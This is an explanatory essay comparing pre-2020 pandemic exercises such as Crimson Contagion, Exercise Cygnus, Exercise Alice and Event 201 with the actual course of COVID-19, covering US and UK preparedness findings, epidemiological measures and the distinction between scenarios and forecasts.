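# Pandemic exercises before 2020, the course of COVID-19, and what the comparison implies for AI scenarios

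## What pandemic exercises are for, and the course COVID-19 took

A pandemic exercise is a rehearsal in which officials, doctors or business leaders respond to an invented outbreak as it unfolds, usually over a few hours or days. Public-health specialists adapted the format from military war games, and it became common in the 2000s. By the end of 2019, governments and research centres had run dozens, including Clade X, Event 201, Crimson Contagion and the British Exercise Cygnus. COVID-19 came to light in the last days of that year, and the exercises can now be compared with a severe real pandemic.

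Commentators disagreed about how well the exercises had anticipated COVID-19. In *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, the journalist Jacob Stern recalls many articles from mid-2020, some admiring the exercises' foresight and others focusing on what they had overlooked. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, from August 2020, credited the exercises with anticipating leaky travel bans and shortages of medical equipment, but said they had missed the shortage of diagnostic tests and the possibility that leaders would reject expert advice.

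The research literature is also divided. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, an analysis of reports from 2016 to 2019, lists muddled command, poor community engagement and inadequate infection control among the main weaknesses, and countries had all of these problems again in 2020. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (GCR means global catastrophic risk) points out that many countries had run pandemic exercises, but that these dealt largely with influenza, which may have shaped what officials expected and left them off guard. These findings are compatible, because an exercise can expose a confused chain of command and still leave its participants with the wrong picture of the disease. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge an exercise as a prediction or as practice. The same question applies to scenarios of AI catastrophe, which researchers write by similar methods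 and readers often take for forecasts.

### Kinds of exercise and their purposes

The World Health Organization's manual for people who run exercises describes a tabletop exercise as a facilitated discussion of an emergency, generally informal and low in stress (WHO, 2017). Participants talk through what they would do. A facilitator gives them scripted pieces of news, called injects, and may jump the story forward by weeks. It is the only type of exercise in the manual that doesn't require an organisation to already have a response plan.

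In a functional exercise, an organisation uses its real command arrangements and procedures to respond to the invented crisis under time pressure. A full-scale exercise also moves staff and equipment in the field. Practitioners often use these terms more loosely. Stern's interviewees call any exercise "functional" if participants carry out a task, such as distributing protective equipment or caring for pretend patients, instead of discussing it.

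Most pandemic exercises were tabletops. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* found this pattern in all six countries it covered. Only Indonesia and Taiwan had run full-scale exercises, one in Bali and one at Taiwan's national airport, where staff handled a suspected bird flu case arriving by plane. A tabletop discussion may well reveal that two agencies both believe they are in charge, but it is much less likely to reveal that a laboratory test does not work, because nobody runs the test. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, told Stern that many failings in the COVID-19 response came from capacities that existed on paper but that nobody had exercised in practice.

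The official purposes are practical. The US government's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), presents exercises as a low-risk setting in which staff learn their roles and organisations check their plans. Evaluators then write an after-action report, which describes what the exercise (or a real emergency) revealed and lists corrections. An exercise that goes badly may therefore still serve its purpose. Benjamin Davies, who led a war game called Urban Outbreak, told Fortune (2020) that the exercise was meant to expose resource gaps and communication failures.

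Some organisers wanted above all to alarm people in power. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American research centre behind several of the best-known tabletop exercises, says it meant Event 201 and its three predecessors to educate senior leaders, unlike exercises that test one organisation's protocols. Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum, which co-hosted Event 201, told Scientific American that he feared leaders were not taking the threat seriously and wanted to make them face its human and economic toll. The anthropologist Andrew Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, reads the much earlier Dark Winter similarly, as an effort to establish biological attack as a serious threat to national security. He traces its structure to Cold War political games, but says that its players, unlike those in the earlier games, faced no thinking adversary.

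The purpose of an exercise affects which disease its organisers choose. An organiser who hopes to alarm a minister has reason to pick a virus that overwhelms hospitals, while a trainer wants one that requires staff to use every procedure. Neither choice is a forecast of which disease is most likely to occur.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Tabletop Exercises* gives exact dates for its own events, and Bourrier and Deml (2022), in *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, give years for most of the European ones. With the remainder from official and press reports, the main exercises before COVID-19 were:

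- 22–23 June 2001: Dark Winter, United States
- 14 January 2005: Atlantic Storm, United States
- From 2006, over two years: influenza games at the US National Defense University (Michigan Public (2020) tells their story)
- 2007: LÜKEX 07, Germany
- April 2008: full-scale exercise in Bali, Indonesia
- February 2016: Exercise Alice, United Kingdom
- 2016: Exercise Cygnet and Exercise Cygnus, United Kingdom
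- January 2017: World Economic Forum exercise, Davos
- 2017: G20 health emergency exercise, Germany
- 15 May 2018: Clade X, United States
- 2018: Exercise Iris, United Kingdom
- 2019: Crimson Contagion, United States
- September 2019: Urban Outbreak, United States
- 18 October 2019: Event 201, United States

### Scenario, reasonable worst case, forecast

A scenario is a detailed story of a possible future. It has no probability attached unless its makers state one. The organisers of Event 201 imagined a coronavirus that killed 65 million people in 18 months, but they did not say how probable that was.

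A reasonable worst case is the most severe version of a risk that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for. In its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), the UK Health Security Agency says its worst cases "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". A well-known example is the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry in an earlier edition of the National Risk Register, the government's public list of national dangers. In that scenario, half the population, about 33.5 million people, falls ill and 2.5 per cent of them die, giving a toll of up to 840,000. The planners made no allowance for people changing their behaviour or for government measures slowing the spread.

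A forecast is a statement about the future that is precise enough to check and has a probability attached. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for example, gives a 5 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years. The line between forecasts and worst-case scenarios is somewhat blurred, because British planners also assign likelihoods to their worst cases, which makes them rough forecasts.

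Readers often confuse exercise scenarios with forecasts. In March 2020 Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* described Event 201's 65 million deaths as an expert panel's "estimate", though one that was probably far too high. In October Gizmodo found the exercise's "forecast" uncannily accurate in its broad outline. By then some people suspected that the organisers must have known something in advance, and Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* explained that similar exercises had been held before without an outbreak following them.

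A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the last hundred years, or 4 per cent a year. If that rate holds and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.96⁵, a little over 18 per cent, which falls within the government's band. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About one in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10 per cent likely will happen. One pandemic therefore cannot show that a forecaster who had said 5 per cent was wrong, because judging calibration takes a long run of forecasts and the run for pandemics is short.

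### The course of COVID-19

The first patients fell ill in early December 2019, or possibly in November, according to the World Economic Forum (2021). On 31 December the health commission of Wuhan, China, disclosed a cluster of pneumonia cases. An early WHO timeline (2020) states that the commission reported the cluster, but according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021), WHO's office in China picked up a press release from the commission's website. WHO did not say until 21 January that there was evidence of the virus passing between people. By early February the disease had reached 24 other countries, according to UN News. Devex's *COVID-19* timeline records that WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023.

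How fast a new virus can spread depends first on its basic reproduction number, or R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows when R0 is above 1. In planning assumptions from September 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used 2.5 as its best estimate for the first strain of the COVID-19 virus. At that rate, one case leads to about 98 new cases in the fifth round of infection. R0 depends on how people live and mix as well as on the virus, and estimates for the same strain ranged from about 2 to 4.

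People confuse the case fatality rate, which is the share of identified cases that die, with the infection fatality rate, which is the share of all infected people who die, tested or not. Suppose a virus infects 20,000 people, doctors identify 2,000 of them and 100 die. The case fatality rate is 5 per cent and the infection fatality rate is 0.5 per cent. Early in an outbreak, researchers can directly compute only the case fatality rate, which usually makes the disease look deadlier than it is.

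A single infection fatality rate describes COVID-19 poorly, because the risk of death rose steeply with age. In a 2022 *Lancet* study, the COVID-19 Forecasting Team, an international research group, estimated that before vaccines a 90-year-old who caught the virus was about 350 times as likely to die as a 30-year-old. A country's average rate therefore depended heavily on how old its people were. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020 that a typical high-income country would have an infection fatality rate five times that of a typical low-income one.

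Michael Johansson and colleagues at the CDC used a model in 2021 to estimate that 59 per cent of COVID-19 transmission came from people without symptoms, with 35 per cent coming from people who later felt ill and 24 per cent from people who never did. The virus also travelled through the air in particles small enough to linger in badly ventilated rooms. WHO told the public in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, and its guidance did not clearly accept this route until 2021.

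Counts of deaths vary with the method. Reported deaths are those that authorities attribute to COVID-19, and they omit people who died untested. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, so they also include patients who died because hospitals were full. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths worldwide for 2020 to 2023 at a little over three times the reported toll. The gap widened as testing declined, and by 2023 there were about nine additional deaths for each reported one.

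The weak point of the method is its estimate of expected deaths. Chen (2026), for instance, projects them from each country's record for 2015 to 2019, and a different projection would give a different excess. Germany is the standard example of this problem. *Where Death Rates Rose the Most During the Pandemic* reproduces WHO's first national figures for 2020 and 2021, which put Germany's excess deaths at 195,000. Critics then showed that WHO's curve of expected German deaths dipped implausibly low, and WHO cut the figure to about 122,000. With that correction, the two-year excess is roughly 280 deaths per 100,000 people in the United States, 220 in the United Kingdom and 150 in Germany.

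The estimated global total has changed less. PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), a release from WHO's regional office for the Americas, gave a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021. WHO's 2026 series implies about 14 million for the same two years.

Britain's medicines regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Russia and China had approved vaccines earlier, before large trials had shown that they worked. A year after the British authorisation, more than half the world's population had received at least one dose, according to the World Economic Forum. As the virus changed, WHO gave Greek letters to the variants that worried it most, and three of them, Alpha, Delta and Omicron, drove successive worldwide waves. The most deaths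 came in 2021, when Delta was circulating and vaccines were already in use.

The economic shock was deep but short. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), world output shrank in 2020 and more than made up the loss in 2021, although many poorer countries recovered more slowly.

The table takes reported deaths from WHO's running count, as relayed by the news agency Trend (2026) for the world and the United States. That count continues for years after the national excess-death figures end, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

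| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First public report | 31 December 2019 | WHO |
| R0 of the first strain | about 2.5 (range 2 to 4) | CDC |
| Infection fatality rate at ages 30, 60 and 90, before vaccines | 0.06%, 1.0%, 20% | COVID-19 Forecasting Team |
| Infection fatality rate, typical low-income and high-income country | 0.23%, 1.15% | Imperial College London |
| Transmission from people without symptoms | 59% | Johansson and colleagues |
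| Reported deaths, world | over 7 million | Trend |
| Reported deaths, US | 1.2 million | Trend |
| Reported deaths, UK and Germany | about 232,000 and 175,000 | WHO dashboard |
| Excess deaths, world, 2020–2023 | 22.1 million (10.4 million in 2021) | WHO |
| Excess deaths, US and UK, 2020–2021 | 932,000 and 149,000 | *Where Death Rates Rose the Most During the Pandemic* |
| Excess deaths, Germany, 2020–2021 | about 122,000 (first estimate 195,000) | WHO, revised |
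| First vaccine authorisation after a large trial | 2 December 2020 | UK medicines regulator |
| WHO lists Alpha, Delta and Omicron as variants of concern | December 2020, May 2021, November 2021 | WHO |
| World output | down about 3% in 2020, up about 6% in 2021 | IMF |

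## The view that the exercises gave the right warnings and were ignored

In the spring of 2020, many commentators took the exercises as proof that the American government had known what would go wrong in a pandemic and had failed to act. Defense One's *We Were Warned* presents this argument as a list of dates. In 2012 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that a pandemic was the only international threat it surveyed that could destroy the American way of life. The intelligence agencies included pandemics in their public survey of threats every year from 2013 to 2019. Eric Toner, who helped to run Clade X and Event 201, recalled that participants left feeling they had to get to work.

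People who hold this view claim that officials had already found the weak points in the response, that these went unfixed for lack of money and attention, and that the response then failed there. They do not claim that the exercises predicted the date or the exact virus. Toner's explanation was that a severe pandemic seems remote to politicians who plan around their terms of office, and that many people find its scale too hard to think about. Presidents spend heavily after an outbreak and lose interest once it fades. By one calculation from 2016, the United States spent at least $100 billion a year on counterterrorism and about $1 billion on pandemics and emerging diseases.

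People who hold this view disagree about whom to blame. Much of the early coverage focused on the Trump administration. Just Security's *Timeline of the Coronavirus Pandemic and U.S. Response* (2020) said the administration had known for years that such a pandemic was possible, but added that earlier administrations had known too. Think Global Health, a site published by the Council on Foreign Relations, went further and called the record a twenty-year failure. Both camps rely most on an exercise called Crimson Contagion.

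### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion as four events in 2019. HHS staff held a tabletop exercise on 23 and 24 January. A second tabletop, on 10 April, added the city of Chicago and the state of Illinois. A seminar on 14 and 15 May added the White House National Security Council and the states due to take part in the final event, a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the functional exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private partners. Staff opened over 35 real operations centres, and a team of controllers played the parts of everyone who was absent.

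Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, directed the exercise. In *Flu Season*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Kadlec (2019) called it the largest pandemic exercise to date, though he counted only 12 participating federal bodies.

In the scenario, a new strain of H7N9, a bird influenza, has begun to pass easily between people. Tourists fall ill in China and carry the virus home by air. A New York Times article, which Pulse Uganda republished as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, adds details from the script. There are 35 tourists in the group, and one of them, a 52-year-old man from Chicago, comes home with a dry cough. His teenage son goes to a large public event the same day. The government's stockpiled H7N9 vaccine does not match the new strain and can serve only as a first, priming dose.

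The exercise began 47 days after the first American case in its scenario. By then the health secretary had declared an emergency, WHO had declared a pandemic, and the country had 12,100 reported cases. The script also included a forecast of a 90 per cent chance that the pandemic would be very severe, with 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead, about half the reported American death toll from COVID-19. These figures were part of the scenario, not HHS's estimate of the real risk.

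### The findings beside the events of 2020

HHS's first finding concerns who leads the federal response to an influenza pandemic. Federal plans named HHS. A 2016 presidential directive allowed this but gave the department no means of assigning work to other departments or paying them for it, and a 2003 directive still put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of coordinating federal operations. Some officials thought HHS was the sole leader, while others thought it led on medical matters and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the disaster agency within Homeland Security, handled everything else.

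The confusion returned in 2020. The fullest account is *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, who interviewed many of the officials involved. HHS led the response until 26 February, when the White House put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of its task force. On 19 March FEMA took over, a role no pandemic plan had assigned it, and one of its officials described "reorganizing the government in two hours". Kadlec learned from a news report that he was to lead his own department's response. HHS had diagnosed the problem correctly, but it had recommended more power for itself, and the White House instead reduced its role.

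Officials in the exercise estimated that making vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion. HHS concluded that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared, that it had far less than that available, and that a special appropriation from Congress could take two months or more. In January 2020 its two emergency funds were nearly empty, and one of them had received no new money since 1999. Alex Azar, the health secretary, told the Senate committee's staff that he had warned the White House budget office in early February that a large funding request would be necessary. The administration sent one to Congress on 24 February and said that no agency had yet run short of money, but numerous officials told the investigators otherwise.

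HHS also thought a nationwide declaration under the Stafford Act, the law that releases federal disaster funds, was unlikely. The act does not list pandemics among major disasters, and it had been used for a disease only in 2000, when West Nile virus reached New York and New Jersey. But President Trump issued a nationwide declaration on 13 March 2020.

The exercises' warnings matched events most closely in medical supplies. HHS found that the United States could not make enough masks, needles, syringes or vaccines for a severe pandemic, and it expected other countries to keep their stocks for their own citizens. By early February 2020 China had nationalised its production of medical supplies and several other countries had restricted exports. Foreign factories made at least 80 per cent of surgical masks, gowns and gloves. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical goods,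 held 12.5 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles), many of them past their expiry date. The CDC had earlier estimated that health workers would need at least 1.7 billion in a pandemic, so the reserve covered less than 1 per cent of the need. The government signed its first large contracts on 21 March, and deliveries in May came to under 2 per cent of the 598 million respirators it had ordered.

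Distribution went wrong in a similar way. During the exercise, states had no standard form for requesting supplies, so they sent in essays, often got no reply, and sent them again. HHS turned down one state's request for ventilators the state believed it already owned. The department's report recommended a strategy for allocating scarce goods, but in the real shortage it distributed masks by population. New Jersey, in the middle of a surge, received less than 5 per cent of the N95 respirators it asked for in March 2020, while North Dakota got more than 73,000 without asking for any. On 19 April officials decided to allocate by need, but they sent out the last of the protective equipment held for the states the same day.

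The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies fill government orders ahead of others. Officials discussed it on the third day of the exercise and could not tell whether it applied to vaccines and masks. HHS's report does little to settle the question, since one passage lists the response to an influenza pandemic among the act's permitted uses and another attributes the doubt to the act not mentioning health care. The law proved usable in 2020. On 18 March Trump signed an order that gave Azar this power over medical supplies, and nine days later he directed Azar to use it to obtain ventilators from General Motors. Government lawyers could have answered the question in the autumn of 2019 with very little effort, which makes it one of the better examples of a warning that somebody should have acted on.

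HHS and FEMA also logged requests for information in separate computer systems, and staff at a single desk retyped entries from one into the other. Senior officials had agreed at an earlier exercise, and again at the May seminar, that HHS would produce a single briefing for the National Security Council. But on the second day of the August exercise, FEMA sent its own briefing, which contained some different information. The data problems of 2020 were only loosely similar, because the worst of them arose earlier, when data was being reported and collected. Several states relied on fax machines and manual entry to report cases, and until March the federal government had no central system for collecting test results and hospital admissions.

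Schools are a more complicated case. In the exercise, the CDC advised states to delay the start of the school year by six weeks, but local districts have the authority to decide, and some opened while others stayed shut. Chicago's health department estimated that closure would cost the city about $40 million a week, and states worried about children who depend on school for a hot meal. In March 2020, by contrast, virtually every public school in the country shut within about two weeks. Districts diverged that autumn, reopening at different times and on different terms.

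HHS listed 33 findings, some of them strengths, and none concerns a diagnostic test that does not work. Yet the CDC's faulty test kits were among the most damaging early failures. They set the country back at least three weeks, and by 29 February 2020 the agency had tested fewer than 1,200 people. The design of the exercise partly explains the gap. It started 47 days into the outbreak. Counting from the first confirmed US case of COVID-19 on 21 January, that would be 8 March, after the weeks in which the real tests failed. The script also gave the players 12,100 known cases, while the authorities had confirmed roughly 500 by 8 March 2020.

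### The January 2017 exercise and the reporting of March 2020

Trump's officials had taken part in a pandemic exercise before Crimson Contagion. On 13 January 2017, a week before his inauguration, the Obama administration hosted at least 30 of his appointees for about three hours. Politico's *Before Trump's inauguration, a warning* (2020) reconstructed the meeting from documents and the accounts of more than a dozen attendees. A 2016 law required the outgoing and incoming teams to hold a joint emergency exercise but did not specify the scenarios. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, included a pandemic because she thought an emerging disease was likely to be one of the gravest risks the new administration faced.

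In her scenario, a new influenza strain, H9N2, overwhelms health systems in Asia and spreads to London before cases appear in California and Texas. According to the briefing, Trump's team should expect shortages of ventilators and antiviral drugs, and a unified national response was "paramount". The team also covered a hurricane, a cyber incident and a terrorist attack that afternoon.

The meeting is weaker evidence for this view than its fame suggests. Roughly two-thirds of Trump's representatives at the meeting had left the administration by March 2020, so it had lost most of the people who heard the warning. Much of the criticism of their attitude comes from former Obama officials, who had an interest in how the meeting was portrayed. Some of them thought the Trump appointees had attended only as a formality, though they made an exception for Tom Bossert, Monaco's successor, whom the White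 House removed in 2018. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, found the exercise useful in principle but very theoretical. None of Politico's sources argued that one meeting could have greatly changed what happened three years later.

Politico published its account on 16 March 2020. Three days later the New York Times revealed a draft report on Crimson Contagion, dated October 2019 and marked "not to be disclosed". The same day, Trump told reporters that "nobody knew there would be a pandemic or epidemic of this proportion". The Times also described a report on the lessons of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, written for the Obama White House by an aide named Christopher Kirchhoff. It identified problems with protective equipment and confusion over travel restrictions. Few of its main criticisms led to action, but one led to the creation of an office for global health security at the National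 Security Council. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, merged that office into another in 2018 and later defended the change as streamlining.

The Times reporters wrote that the planning took place "many layers down in the bureaucracy" and apparently never got enough attention from the top of the executive branch or from Congress. They did not quite say that leaders had read the warnings and dismissed them, which would be a different fault with a different remedy.

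The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intelligence officials' early alarms about possible pandemic went unheeded* (21 March 2020) reported that the intelligence agencies had issued classified alerts in January and February about the virus then spreading from China. These alerts are not evidence about the quality of the exercises, although many readers have probably confused the two kinds of warning. The Senate committee's staff later found that the health, defence and homeland security officials they interviewed had first learned of the virus from a public report at the end of December. Homeland Security continued to rate the immediate risk to the United States as low until 28 February.

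### Whether there was time to act

The main objection to this view is that officials had too little time to act on the warnings. Kadlec's covering message to the Crimson Contagion report is dated 9 December 2019, and the report's cover is dated January 2020. The first public report of COVID-19 came on 31 December. Even counting from the last day of the exercise in August, officials had about four and a half months. That is too little time to build a mask industry, and a $10 billion contingency fund would have needed an act of Congress. Toner himself told Defense One that preparing for a pandemic takes years.

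The White House told the Times that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on influenza vaccines, which Trump signed on 19 September 2019. The order aimed to speed up and expand vaccine production, but it did not settle who would lead a response or where the masks would come from.

HHS also shared some of its findings. On 4 December Kadlec told the House subcommittee that the exercise had shown a need for extra funding and a lack of domestic manufacturing capacity for almost every pandemic supply. But the full report carried instructions to share it strictly on a need-to-know basis and keep it locked up, and HHS released it only in September 2020, in response to a freedom of information request. Some of the warning about supplies was also lost at the local level. *Public Health Preparedness Successes* (Shields and Shipman-Amuwo, 2019), a presentation by two Chicago health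 officials a month after the exercise, would not have led a hospital manager in the audience to expect a national shortage of masks. It listed ten successes, including the deployment of protective equipment and the city's request to the national stockpile, and its areas for improvement had entries such as "issues with communication".

The objection about timing is sound for factories and budgets, but weaker for inexpensive fixes such as a standard request form, a single briefing or a legal opinion on the Defense Production Act. It also does not excuse what officials did once the virus had appeared. Kadlec had signed a report stating that imports would fail in a pandemic and that any delay in buying would let other countries take what was available. Yet in mid-February 2020 his department assessed that there were "no known immediate problems with medical supply chains", according to the Senate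 committee's staff. Earlier that month, the State Department had flown 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China. From January onwards, an American manufacturer repeatedly offered to increase its output, and the government declined to engage. An official who took the exercise seriously would have placed orders in January, but the manufacturer's messages alone could have led to the same decision. The episode is therefore better evidence about decision-making in those weeks than about the value of the exercise.

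Another reply to the objection is that many of the findings were old. The Senate staff counted more than ten preparedness recommendations, made since 2007 by federal auditors, the HHS inspector general and HHS itself, that nobody had carried out. Three had been outstanding for over a decade: to settle how HHS and Homeland Security divide leadership, to coordinate better with the states, and to build information systems that work together. All three problems appeared again in Crimson Contagion. In 2017 an internal memorandum at the White House budget office had identified a likely shortage of protective equipment and "an alarming shortage of vaccines and even syringes". The date on the report hardly matters to anyone who, like Think Global Health, blames two decades of American government. British officials had also left much of the work arising from Exercise Cygnus undone.

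The same history also casts doubt on the value of the exercises, however. If officials had known since 2007 that leadership was muddled and the stockpile too small, they learned little about either problem from Crimson Contagion, and another exercise was unlikely to make them act when earlier ones had not. It is also too simple to say that governments ignored the warnings, because successive administrations spent heavily to address the one that applied most narrowly to influenza. Kadlec told Congress that federal investment had raised domestic capacity for influenza vaccine from about 60 million doses to more than 600 million.

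## The view that planners rehearsed the wrong disease

British governments also prepared mainly for influenza, and some critics think this choice explains more of what went wrong in 2020 than any failure to heed warnings. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) makes this case most fully. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel people to give evidence. The inquiry obtained more than 200 witness statements and heard 68 witnesses for this first report, which covers preparedness and concludes that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic".

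That sentence rests on two criticisms. The first is that planners hardly considered pandemics other than influenza. The second is that they assumed nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, which left the government only to cope with the sick and the dead. Hallett makes both criticisms and traces the failings to the way the government assessed risk.

### From one worst case to a national plan

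The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled a classified assessment of the emergencies that might strike the UK. For each group of risks, it used a single reasonable worst case scenario. A scenario qualified if it met a minimum likelihood (in 2014 and 2016, a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years) and its consequences were representative of the group. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, warned in 2010 that people might read such scenarios as predictions.

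Infectious disease had two scenarios. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new infection other than influenza, and the Department of Health based it on SARS, the coronavirus that caused outbreaks in several countries in 2002 and 2003. Hallett gives the figures from three assessments:

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza: deaths | Pandemic influenza: other casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
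|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 50% of the population (30 million) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 50% of the population (32.8 million) | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the other infectious disease scenario, with none in between. COVID-19 killed well over 200,000 people in Britain even with lockdowns and vaccines, a toll between those of the two scenarios.

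The low figures for emerging diseases had a weak basis. In February 2013 an expert committee advised that an event like SARS was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department then treated a SARS-like outbreak as the worst case planners needed to consider.

The two scenarios also treated countermeasures differently. The influenza figures left them out because their effect would depend on the virus. The 2019 scenario for an emerging disease assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) would bring the outbreak under control. Neither scenario combined a pandemic with an attempt to trace and isolate cases, so a reader of both could easily conclude that tracing was for small outbreaks and that large ones would run their course.

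From 2005 the assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the gravest civil emergency facing the country. The government's only pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health published in 2011 and never updated, was for influenza. According to the strategy, it would almost certainly "not be possible to contain or eradicate a new virus", abroad or on arrival in Britain. The aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three. Healthy people would carry on with their daily lives as far as possible, and the government would rely on them to follow its advice voluntarily. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted the same strategy. When Scotland produced its own risk assessment in 2018, officials essentially replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones.

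England's capacity reflected these plans. For dangerous airborne infections other than pandemic influenza, it had four new treatment centres with two beds each. Public Health England (PHE), the agency then responsible for health protection, regarded a few hundred cases of such a disease as a large outbreak and never planned to carry out mass testing. Successive risk assessments stated that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, and Hallett doubts that a national plan ever existed.

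The exercises came last in this chain. Organisers tested the existing plans against the highest-ranked scenario. Participants could therefore discover that the country had too little mortuary space, but they had little occasion to ask whether they could prevent the deaths.

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, which ran from 18 to 20 October 2016, followed this pattern closely. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes it as a command post exercise, a form of functional exercise. More than 950 people took part, working from their usual offices where possible and communicating by email, by telephone and in meetings. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the health services, the three devolved governments, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together local public services to plan for emergencies. The timetable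 centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, two for officials and two for ministers. Eight people playing journalists rang press offices and published stories on imitation news sites.

The scenario concerned "swan flu", an H2N2 influenza that emerges in June. When the exercise begins, Britain is in the seventh week of its response and vaccine is still on order. About 25 to 40 per cent of people are expected to fall ill, and about 1.5 per cent of British patients are expected to die. Participants had to plan for 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The authorities stopped giving precautionary antiviral drugs to patients' households three weeks earlier, and they advise schools to stay open.

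So the exercise began after any chance of containing the virus had passed. British plans divided pandemic response into detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery, and Cygnus covered only treatment and escalation. These phases formally included stronger measures to disrupt transmission, but participants mostly dealt with overload. Their main policy decision was to introduce population-based triage, under which hospitals that can no longer treat everyone reserve care for patients likely to benefit. The organisers did not convene SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, and instead supplied conclusions from a simulated meeting held in 2014. Public Health England acknowledges that this was artificial.

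Its report found that the command structure was sound, but that British plans and capacity were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It grouped 22 detailed lessons under four main findings, and work on 14 of the lessons was still incomplete in June 2020. The first finding was that nobody had an overview of the response. At least eight other documents accompanied the 2011 strategy, and some of the plans and organisations it mentioned no longer existed. The government also needed to have legislation ready in advance to relax rules that would hamper hospitals and essential services.

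The third finding was that officials had relied on guesses about how the public would react. They had no communications strategy to explain triage. One mock press statement read "the UK is well prepared for Swan Flu" while the health service was warning that hospitals would be full within days. Finally, local services lacked the capacity to care for the sick and handle the dead. Hospitals proposed to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support those patients.

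### Exercises Alice and Iris

British officials had also rehearsed for coronaviruses. After SARS they held Exercise Shipshape in June 2003, which produced lessons on contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment and care homes. Two later exercises were based on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012. MERS kills about a third of known patients but has spread between people mainly in hospitals.

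Exercise Alice took place in London on 15 February 2016, eight months before Cygnus. Sally Davies (2016), then England's chief medical officer, commissioned it after an outbreak of MERS in South Korea. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day tabletop exercise with 32 participants from the agency, the Department of Health and the health service. The department's delegation included Chris Whitty, who succeeded Davies in 2019 and became one of the government's main advisers on COVID-19. In the scenario, 60 travellers return from Saudi Arabia. Ten days later, three of them go to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

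Participants argued most about isolation. They used "quarantine" and "self-isolation" interchangeably, although most understood the first as compulsory and the second as voluntary. They wanted to know more about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed holding contacts in hotels, as South Korea had done, but were unsure whether British law allowed it. The most practical suggestion was that contacts should isolate at home and hear from health staff every day. Participants did not settle the question, and asked for a plan comparing the costs and benefits of each option for people with and without symptoms.

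Participants also found that there was no systematic way to take samples from people outside hospital, and they wanted a live database of contacts. Protective equipment was central to the discussion. Many staff had still not absorbed the infection-control lessons of the recent Ebola epidemic, and someone suggested using the pandemic stockpiles to ensure there was enough equipment.

Alice produced 12 actions, but the report's column for the body responsible for each one is blank. UKHSA (2023), PHE's successor, said in answer to an information request that several of the actions, including a training video on protective equipment, were outside PHE's remit. According to Hallett, the department never completed the briefing paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. It had also begun a separate study of quarantine in East Asia, but had suspended it by September 2016 and had not resumed it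 when COVID-19 arrived.

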